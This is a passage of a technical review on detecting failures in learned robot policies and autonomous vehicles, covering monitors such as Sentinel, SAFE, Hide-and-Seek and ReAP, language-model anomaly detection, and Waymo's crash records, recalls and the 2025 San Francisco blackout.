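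Disagreement between a robot's successive plans can be harmless, because its policy may have learned two good ways to grip a bottle and choose between them at random. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents a monitor, Sentinel, that therefore compares whole sets of plans sampled at successive steps. If both grips appear in both sets, the sets agree.

A policy can fail even when its plans are perfectly consistent with one another, such as by repeatedly wiping a spot that is already clean. To detect such failures, Sentinel also gives a vision-language model video of the rollout and questions about whether the robot is making progress on the task.

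Xu and colleagues tested Sentinel's plan comparison without its video check. Sampling 256 plans took 1.45 seconds at each step, while computing their own score took 0.04 seconds or less. The plan comparison was sometimes the most accurate method, but it raised alarms only after the time a successful rollout normally takes, when a simple time limit would also have flagged a problem.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only the plans that the policy produces, so it needs no extra samples. It divides the average distance between the old and new plans by the range of the planned movement, because a small mismatch matters more when the arm moves slowly and precisely. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12, 14 and 16 cm over the next four moments, and the new plan puts it at 10, 11, 12 and 13 cm. The average difference is 1.5 cm and the new plan covers 3 cm,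 so the score is 0.5. In a movement covering 30 cm, the same difference would score only 0.05.

A single change of plan can be sensible, so they smooth the score over time, giving each new value a weight of one tenth. A sudden change then has little effect, while persistent disagreement raises the score. A second monitor measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's current features and those from its training data. The system raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. Together, the two monitors add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each step.

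The system was tested on six tasks with a real robot, with about 80 rollouts per policy on each task. The table shows average precision with π0.5, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score roughly the share of rollouts that fail.

| Task | Plan agreement | Feature distance | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Stacking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
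| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Plan agreement worked best where the failing robot moved jerkily, as in the block and kitchen tasks. Feature distance tended to detect more failures where the robot kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on movements that didn't suit the scene. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. With π0.5, however, plan agreement alone averaged 0.83 over the six tasks, compared with 0.77 for the combination, because the combination also includes the weaker monitor's false alarms. The stronger reason to add feature distance is that it usually detects failures earlier.

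Both scores can stay low when a robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instructions. This probably happened in the factory trial, where the policy left the cable half-seated and stopped as it would after a successful insertion.

### Learning from failures as well

A policy that fails in four out of ten rollouts provides plenty of failures for training a monitor. SAFE, a method described in the paper of the same name, trains a *probe*, a small network that takes another network's features as input. The features come from the last layer of a vision-language-action model, just before the model turns them into movements. People label each rollout only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.

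One version of the probe computes a value between 0 and 1 at each moment and adds these values up:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where e_t is the list of features at moment t, g is the small network, and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this sum up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. Another version, an LSTM, has a memory of earlier moments and gives a single score between 0 and 1.

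*SAFE* tests monitors on four combinations of policy and simulator. The monitors trained on rollouts from some tasks, while other tasks appeared only in the test. The table shows average AUROCs. Its first row covers only the two policies that assign probabilities to their movements.

| Monitor | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability the policy gives to any part of a movement | 55.8% | 61.6% |
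| Mahalanobis distance between features | 80.3% | 67.5% |
| Distance to the most similar stored features | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| SAFE, with memory | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| SAFE, adding up values | 81.4% | 78.0% |

As with image classifiers, a policy's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was failing, while its features were much more informative. The probe was hardly better than measuring distances to stored successes and failures on familiar tasks, but it had an advantage on unseen ones. In a plot of one policy's features, those from failing rollouts on different tasks lay in the same region, which may explain the advantage, since a probe could learn where that region is.

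"Unseen" has different meanings for the probe and the policies, so the probe's smaller drop (from about 82% to 78%, compared with 80–90% to 30–60% for the policies) does not establish that noticing failures generalises better than acting. The policies' success rates fell on tasks they had not learned. In most of the simulator tests of the probe, the policies had trained on all the tasks, and only the probe had not. These results show that what a probe learns about failing at one task carries over to another, as long as the policy has trained on both.

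On a real arm, *SAFE* tested 13 tasks using a policy with no further training for them, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. The equal numbers matter because a probe could otherwise score well just by recognising which tasks usually fail. The probe that adds up values did best here too, while the one with memory only roughly matched the best distance measure.

### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar failures

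SAFE treats every moment of a failed rollout as a sign of failure, including those before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues argue that this mislabels many normal movements. If a robot grips a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE treats the grip as a sign of failure too. Their probe, Hide-and-Seek, trains on the same labels but has to meet two requirements. Its highest score in a failed rollout must exceed its highest score in a successful one by a set margin. Within a failed rollout, its scores must also be higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it. By meeting these requirements, the probe learns when a rollout probably went wrong.

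The experiments tested the method with π0.5 on the cube and kitchen task sets. The distance-based monitors were also given examples of failures. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Monitor | Cubes, seen tasks | Cubes, unseen | Kitchen, seen | Kitchen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.3% | 68.1% | 77.9% | 63.0% |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 69.9% | 66.0% | 89.5% | 83.7% |
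| SAFE, adding up values | 99.2% | 79.7% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 96.6% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

SAFE's result fell by almost 20 points on unseen cube tasks but rose on unseen kitchen tasks, so such figures evidently depend heavily on which tasks researchers hold out. Hide-and-Seek's result varied much less on these tasks, but it fell from 85.6% to 71.3% in a simulator with more varied tasks.

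Monitors that measure unfamiliarity can do little better than chance on new tasks. With OpenVLA, an older vision-language-action model, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% on seen tasks to 51% on unseen ones. The balanced accuracy of FAIL-Detect's best score fell from 66% to 55%. Every moment of a new task is somewhat unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity is no longer a good sign that the robot is failing.

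All these tests hold out tasks but not kinds of failure. Robots miss their grip and drop things in almost any task, so a probe trained on such failures has already seen similar ones when it is tested on a new task. A stricter test would remove every drop from the training data and check whether the probe still detected drops, or would smear the camera lens of a robot whose earlier failures all happened with a clean lens. Every failure was new to FAIL-Detect as Xu and colleagues ran it, so its balanced accuracy of about 75% is probably a better guide than Hide-and-Seek's 91–97% to how well monitors detect unforeseen failures.

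### Preparing a monitor for changed conditions

An engineer can also make a monitor more robust by deliberately varying the conditions under which its training data is collected. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added objects and clutter to scenes and reworded the robot's instructions, for example from "pick up the cube" to "grab the cube". They reran the policy under these conditions and used the rollouts to train a SAFE probe and set its threshold. They then tested the probe under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions.

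The extra rollouts raised the F1 score on a real arm, averaged over nine thresholds, from 0.41 to 0.54 with the policy π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with a related policy, π0-FAST. However, a monitor that flagged every rollout as a failure would have scored 0.73 with π0, well above either probe, and 0.77 with π0-FAST.

An F1 score of 0.73 for flagging every rollout implies that about 58% of the π0 rollouts failed, and frequent alarms raise F1 when failures are so common. A monitor that flags everything would be useless because it would never let the robot finish. Still, the comparison shows how weak the π0 probe was under changed conditions, even after training for them.

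*SAFECAST* also reports a figure labelled ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST. This figure isn't comparable with SAFE's AUROCs because it covers only the range between the nine thresholds. A monitor that flags everything would score 0 on it but 0.5 on ordinary AUROC.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike the ones they prepared for. Adding a toy and a marker pen to the table makes a threshold more tolerant of clutter, but the engineer still has to guess what might change.

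### Early warning and late recognition

Detecting a failure after it has happened is easier than predicting it, and most of the measures above don't separate the two. SAFE's AUROCs use the highest score in the whole rollout, so a monitor gets the same credit for an alarm in the last second as for one in the first. A late alarm is still useful if the robot can pick the bottle up again or call someone, but if the bottle is glass and could break, the alarm has to come before the drop.

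Many of the alarms in these experiments followed a visible mistake. FAIL-Detect's scores jumped when the gripper lost its hold on the nut and when the hammer slipped during a handover. On the real arm, SAFE raised alarms after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper. A sudden slip may give no earlier sign in the camera images. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound and touch sensing, which might reveal it sooner.

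There is also some evidence of earlier warning. In the SAFE experiments, people marked when each failed rollout went wrong, and the probe could sometimes detect the failure before that point. Park and colleagues had a language model mark the start of each failure in videos of simulated rollouts, and their alarms came close to those times. Their result on the unseen cube tasks fell from 91% to 80% when they used a measure that penalises delay.

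How early an alarm comes depends on the task. Seligmann and colleagues averaged the time to an alarm over different thresholds, counting missed failures as detected at the end of the rollout. With π0.5, their combined monitor took about a tenth of the available time to raise an alarm on the stacking task, but about half on the cups task. A policy in an unfamiliar scene may show signs of trouble from the start, while one that makes a mistake halfway through a familiar task can hardly show any before the mistake.

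### Is noticing easier than doing?

The results with π0.5 and Hide-and-Seek are the best evidence in these experiments that a small network can detect a policy's failures fairly reliably, even when the policy itself can't avoid them. In the cube tasks, the policy succeeded in 61% of rollouts. Suppose it attempts 100 of these tasks, and the monitor stops 91% of failing rollouts and lets 91% of successful ones continue, in line with its balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. The monitor would stop about 36 of the 39 failing rollouts and 5 of the 61 successful ones. Of the 59 rollouts allowed to finish, 56 would succeed, or 95%.

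To succeed, the policy has to get every step right, while the monitor needs to detect only one clear sign of trouble and can wait until the bottle is on the floor. The policy has learned only to imitate recorded movements. Its features may indicate that a grip has failed, but if few demonstrations show how to recover, it has not learned what to do next. Kim and colleagues addressed this by recording five demonstrations of recovery.

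The comparison still favours the monitor, because guessing would score 50% and the task was easier than it would be in a good factory. If the monitor had the same detection and false alarm rates on an arm that failed as rarely as Kim and colleagues' did, only about 1 in 16 of its alarms would be real.

Such an arm would also produce very few failures for training. *SAFE* used 30 failures for each task on the real arm. At 2 failures in 324 operations, collecting 30 would take about 4,900 operations, or 15 runs as long as the one in the factory. The better a robot performs its routine, the longer it takes to collect enough failures to train a probe. Simulation can partly solve this problem. In the *SAFECAST* experiments, a probe that trained on simulated rollouts and used real ones only to set its threshold did better than one that used a small set of real rollouts for both.

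## Experiments with language models that judge whether a scene is abnormal

Robots have few examples of failures to learn from. A model trained on much of the internet's text and images might make up for this shortage, because people describe and photograph a wide range of odd things. It may be able to identify a shoe among bottles as out of place without any example from the robot's own task.

### Familiar parts in a misleading combination

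Tesla's driving software once detected a stream of traffic lights in its path because a truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights. The detections were correct. Trucks and traffic lights are both common in driving data, so a detector of unfamiliar objects has nothing to flag.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call this a *semantic anomaly*, an unusual combination of individually familiar things that misleads the system as a whole. Another example is a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, which has made Teslas brake unnecessarily. A semantic anomaly differs from a semantic shift, in which the object itself is of an unknown kind.

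### Asking about each object in turn

Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt both cases in a driving simulator and added scenes with a strange object in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. Their monitor checks the scene twice a second:

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a list of phrases such as "a car on the road", using a vocabulary the researchers wrote.
2. A program inserts the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model.
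3. For each object, the model answers whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
4. The model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

The table compares this monitor with the Mahalanobis distance between image features and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is.

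| Monitor | Anomalies detected (of 50) | False alarms (1,585 normal observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, given correct object lists | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The scoring favours frequent alarms. An anomaly counted as detected if any check raised an alarm while it was in view, but the false-alarm rate was calculated per check. In the episodes with anomalies, the language model raised false alarms on 12% of normal checks. Random alarms at that rate would detect 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten checks, or five seconds. Still, a monitor using the Mahalanobis distance raised about as many false alarms overall and detected only half as many anomalies, so the language model's answers did contain information about whether a scene was abnormal.

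In episodes with nothing but ordinary traffic lights, 46% of checks raised a false alarm. Many of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes labelled a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the monitor received correct object lists from the simulator, the false alarm rate fell to 15%. The monitor was also poor at finding the object detector's own mistakes, because a language model that receives only a list of objects can't check it against the picture. It flagged 9% of the mistakes and 42% of correct detections, while SCOD flagged 80% of the mistakes with a similar false alarm rate.

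The model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. In two cases that the model got wrong, Elhafsi and colleagues reversed its verdict just by listing the same objects in a different order. Its explanations also closely followed the prompt's worked example, in which a car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green traffic light. Whoever wrote that example had already thought of harmless objects that look like traffic signals, and most of the test anomalies were of that type. The elephants and boats were not of that type, and the monitor detected all of them.

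### Odd scenes are not the same as failures

In a second experiment, a simulated arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls. Elhafsi and colleagues placed an extra object on the table, either one that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, or one that didn't. The language model flagged 86% of the scenes with a look-alike and 16% of the others. An autoencoder, a network that flags images it reconstructs badly, flagged 51% and 24% respectively.

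The policy failed more often with a look-alike in the scene (54% of rollouts) than with another object (46%) or no extra object (about 30%). But the language model's verdicts didn't predict which rollouts would fail. Among rollouts with a look-alike, it flagged 113 of the 136 failures (83%) and 103 of the 114 successes (90%), partly because it was prompted to flag any similarity "just in case". The policy also failed in ways unrelated to the extra object, such as reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table. General knowledge about spatulas and blocks doesn't help predict these failures, but a probe on the policy's own features is more likely to work.

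### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

A language model that writes out its reasoning can take several seconds to answer, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a fast monitor to flag possible anomalies and a slower one to judge whether they matter.

The fast monitor turns a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. It compares the new embedding e with stored embeddings e₁, e₂, … from the robot's normal operation:

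s(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and smaller when they diverge. If the most similar stored scene gives 0.95, the score is −0.95, and if it gives only 0.6, the score rises to −0.6, which means the new scene is more unusual. The threshold accepts 95% of normal scenes. Like other one-class detectors, the fast monitor needs only a record of normal work.

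After an alarm, a larger language model decides whether the robot can continue or should use one of its fallbacks, such as landing in a field. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step, and for 65% and 6% when it answered immediately.

Meanwhile, a planner keeps the fallbacks reachable. It continually computes a route to each one and keeps the first part of all the routes identical for as long as the model may take to answer. The robot can follow this shared part while it waits, then take the branch the model selects.

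Suppose, for example, that a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Suppose also that the fast check takes 0.05 seconds and the slow answer takes 3 seconds.

| While waiting, the car | Distance before the answer | Speed at the answer | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its speed | 45.8 m | 15 m/s | 18.8 m | 64.5 m |
| slows at 3 m/s² | 32.3 m | 6 m/s | 3.0 m | 35.3 m |

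If the obstacle is 50 m away, the car that keeps its speed hits it at about 47 km/h, while the one that slows down stops nearly 15 m short of it. If the model classifies the object as harmless, the car that slowed down has lost about two seconds by the time it regains its speed.

In 500 simulated drone flights, Sinha and colleagues' planner always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger did so in 15%. They proved that the robot will reach the chosen fallback if the language model answers within the allotted time. The proof doesn't cover anomalies that the fast monitor misses or bad choices by the language model.

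The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. Sinha and colleagues also measured the delays on a real drone's computer. The fast check took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. With a delay of 19 seconds, the car in the example would stop after 5 seconds and then stand in the road for another 14. These figures date from 2024 and depend on the model and the network, so newer systems may answer sooner.

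False alarms are also a problem for a vehicle that slows down at each one. If 5% of normal checks exceed the threshold and the robot makes ten checks a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car would need a much stricter threshold. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the robot remember which anomalies proved harmless. In one of their drone flights, a keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the landing continue.

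A robot arm can usually wait for an answer, so it suits the vision-language checks in Rolland and colleagues' soldering monitor and in Agia's Sentinel.

### Teaching a model what failed manipulation looks like

General models often misjudge what robot arms are doing, so several groups have trained vision-language models on examples of failure. For *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) created these examples by altering successful demonstrations in a simulator. Their program produces seven kinds of failure: the gripper doesn't close, loses its grip, goes to the wrong place, turns to the wrong angle, doesn't turn, performs steps in the wrong order, or handles the wrong object. They generated 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks. The trained model, AHA, judges whether a step succeeded and, if it failed, explains why.

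None of the tasks in the table appeared in its training. The figures are the percentage of correct answers about success or failure.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks in the same simulator | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| Four tasks in another simulator | 69% | 97% | 100% |
| Seven tasks on a real robot | 55% | 57% | 64% |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the same program created the failures in both simulators, so the new tasks involved familiar kinds of failure. GPT-4o also got nearly everything right with only five examples. On the real robot, AHA outperformed GPT-4o with examples by 7 percentage points. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures it trained on.

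Later projects have tried to broaden the training data. For *Guardian* (2025), Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues altered both real and simulated robot recordings to produce about 36,000 examples. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) uses real failures, on the grounds that the gap between simulation and reality limits what models can learn from simulated ones. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) argues that models like AHA reduce the problem to classification by assuming a fixed set of failures, and that general models perform worse without specialised training.

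### Failures that a camera barely shows

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, contradicts that last claim. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, most of them on real robots. About three quarters of the failures were unstaged. The models had to judge from the recording and the robot's instruction whether each finished attempt had succeeded.

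The best model, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. GPT-4o scored 69%, Guardian 63% and a model trained on the real failures from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* 59%. All five models trained specifically to detect failures did worse than the general models they were built from. AHA was not among the five, but this result suggests that training on one collection of failures can reduce a model's general ability. Navasardyan and colleagues also point out that staged failures can contain traces of the staging, which a model may learn to recognise instead of the failure.

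The comparison also casts doubt on AHA's 64% on a real robot. That figure comes from a collection called RoboFail, and the recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues took from the same project contain only failures. If the version that Duan and colleagues used also contains only failures, the 64% measures how often AHA detects a failure, without measuring how often it raises a false alarm.

The models' accuracy depended most on the kind of evidence a recording contained. They were nearly always right when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. When success depended on contact, they did little better than guessing, and none exceeded 60% on contact-heavy assembly tasks. Typical failures were a peg that stopped just short of its hole, or a gripper that looked closed but had never touched the part. The half-seated cable in the factory trial was one such failure. Images show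 force only through its effects, which may be as small as a fraction of a millimetre.

When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded, so a monitor that relied on them could miss failures. More reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones. Cropping the image to the region that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points, so at least some errors came from overlooking visible detail. The comparison didn't include the strongest general models of 2026, which may do better, but a larger model still can't detect a contact that the camera didn't record.

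### From visible failure to the risk of an action

All of these models judge what has already happened. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) also try to judge an action before the robot performs it. Their monitor contains no language model, but it uses general knowledge in the form of DINOv2 image features.

ReAP has two parts, a detector and a predictor. The detector learns to estimate a risk between 0 and 1 from the current image's features. It trains on successful and failed rollouts, labelled only by outcome. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful rollout, while in a failed rollout it rises linearly from 0 at the first moment to 1 at the last. The predictor uses the current features and the policy's next planned movements to estimate what the features will be after those movements. The detector's final stage then scores these predicted features. ReAP raises an alarm if either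 the present or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

The table shows simulation results for four policies. The last column gives the average share of a failed rollout that had passed before the alarm, counting missed failures as 100%.

| Policy | Balanced accuracy | Time before alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 33% |
| π0 | 87% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 79% | 31% |
| Fast-WAM | 78% | 59% |

On a real arm, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test rollouts per task. ReAP's main advantage is speed. With OpenVLA, another monitor was more accurate, at 81%, but its alarms came on average 81% of the way through the rollout.

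The predictor does use the planned movements, since its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues gave it movements from a different rollout of the same task. But its horizon is only ten movements, or one with OpenVLA, and used alone it was about as accurate as the detector. With OpenVLA, the alarm came 45% of the way through the rollout when the detector was used alone and 33% of the way through when both were used. Any second source of alarms would probably produce some of that gain.

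The monitor is fast enough to run during a task. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 needs to plan its movements. RoboMeter, a model trained on a large collection of robot recordings to estimate progress, takes 109 milliseconds and is about as accurate as ReAP's detector alone.

However, ReAP doesn't remove the need to collect failures. For the real arm, Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each task on 40 to 200 rollouts of that task. They expect a monitor's performance on new tasks to depend on which tasks and failures it was trained on. DINOv2's original features grouped images mainly by task and placed successful and failed attempts close together. The two separated only after the features were trained on failures.

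### What general knowledge can replace

General knowledge helps most with the truck carrying traffic lights, because a short description is enough to show what is wrong. But an online article and a video had already reported the two Tesla cases, and the language model that Elhafsi and colleagues used may have been trained on such reports. That possibility hardly matters to an engineer who wants the car to handle that truck, but it weakens the evidence that the model can recognize anomalies nobody has reported.

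Sinha and colleagues found that general knowledge worked better when combined with the robot's own record. In written scenarios for a warehouse robot, a car and an air taxi, their fast monitor detected anomalies more accurately than GPT-4 did when asked directly, as long as the stored scenes covered enough of what the robot normally encounters. An embedding model with 110 million parameters often did about as well as models more than sixty times its size.

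The record of ordinary scenes has to be broad, however. In simulated driving, Sinha and colleagues also compared camera images directly with stored ones, using features from CLIP. The method detected 86% of anomalies, with false alarms on 5% of normal images. The false alarm rate rose to 57% when the stored images came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, so that the test routes were new. An engineer who uses such a model doesn't need to collect examples of strange objects but still has to record ordinary journeys on the roads where the car will drive.

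## Robotaxis in service: fleet records and accident investigations

Driverless taxis spend all day in ordinary traffic, so they eventually meet unusual events that nobody staged. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that it provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in the state. Crash records now allow a reasonable estimate of how safely its cars handle everyday driving. The evidence on unusual events consists of recall reports, regulators' letters and investigations of single collisions. These often show whether a car failed to detect the event, detected it but responded badly, or stopped to wait for remote help.

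### Crashes in everyday driving

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind reported to police. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, based on crash reports from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rate for human drivers as 4.06.

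| Driverless Waymo cars | Rate per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All crashes, Phoenix | 76% lower |
| All crashes, Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| All crashes, San Francisco | 35% lower |
| All crashes, Austin (few miles) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving no other vehicle | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle running into the back of the car | 40% lower |

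The researchers had to use a lot of judgement to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Until 2025 they had to include minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers, by contrast, leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of each crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if someone merely complained of pain and then left. Of 736 crashes from all companies, only 22% met this standard.

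Other readers might have counted the crashes differently, but even with twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still have been 37% lower than for human drivers. Because 64 Waymo crashes is a small number, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 60% to 76% fewer crashes.

Some differences in where and how the cars drove favour Waymo in comparisons with human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars stayed off freeways, where 22% of human drivers' reported crashes happen. They also often drove empty, which helps to explain the low injury rate. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep, so an alert, sober driver on the same streets would be harder to beat.

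Unusual events make up so little of 50 million miles of driving that a crash rate averaged over that distance mostly reflects everyday driving and can't show how well the cars cope with rare events. The cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, as one would expect of software that can't be distracted by a phone. Fifty million miles is less than a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need, even with a perfect record, to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. The comparison also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as when a stationary car blocks a fire engine.

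### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they did this without notable trouble for the first few hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

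At some of these signals, however, the software requested confirmation from a remote worker that the car could go, and the car waited. Remote workers advise Waymo's cars on the safest action but don't steer them, and the car then normally carries on by itself, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than usual and the answers slowed. Cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

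Waymo's filing lists 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the cars in the rest. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the filing doesn't give a failure rate at dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made no more than about one stop for every four crossings.

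The consequences were serious in a few cases. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county's transport authority, describes at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. (The same account mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to count stops as cars.)

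The cars had mostly perceived the anomaly correctly. The trouble arose because they asked a person for help when the software was slightly unsure. This works well when requests come from different cars for unrelated reasons, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need an answer at once.

Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes, for a total of 160 crossings a minute, and five remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. If the cars send confirmation requests at 5% of crossings, eight requests come in each minute and the workers keep up. At 10%, 16 requests come in and the backlog grows by six a minute. After ten minutes, 60 cars are waiting at intersections, and the next one to stop will wait six minutes. Robotaxis can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, cites pictures of this and suggests that remote workers may struggle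 to clear such a jam if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small. It has since given its cars information about regional power cuts. This is a sensible fix because a dark traffic signal is unusual except during a blackout, and the cars had been assessing each one without that context. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests.

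These repairs deal with blackouts. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut the phone network as well as the power, and cars that couldn't reach a remote worker would need another safe way to respond.

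Outsiders know little about how much help the cars need. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars. That month, Senator Edward Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He complains that companies' standards and qualifications for this work vary widely (Markey, 2026).

### Floods, school buses and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, in San Antonio according to The Next Web (2026). The car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo described this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop for a lane it may be unable to cross.

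Perception and response are hard to separate here, though the car seems to have perceived the anomaly and responded badly. A car can safely drive through a shallow puddle, so the software has to both detect water and estimate its depth, which may not be clear from the surface. If it can't estimate the depth, the right response depends on weighing a needless stop on a fast road against the loss of the car.

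Waymo's first repair for the 3,791 recalled vehicles required good forecasts rather than better perception. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep the vehicles away from places and times with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

An earlier recall concerned school buses, which are an everyday sight. In American states, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. The software had a feature to keep the cars out of the way of buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes wrongly determined that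 the stationary car was blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished correcting the software in November. The cars hit nobody, and according to the report, their sensors could still detect pedestrians. The anomaly arose from a conflict between two reasonable rules in the software, not from anything strange in the scene, since the software had handled such buses without this error before the update.

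Waymo's cars showed both kinds of failure at roadworks. On two days in April 2026, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the second group to the software prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Waymo had full recordings of all seven incidents but evidently could not or did not assign them to one cause.

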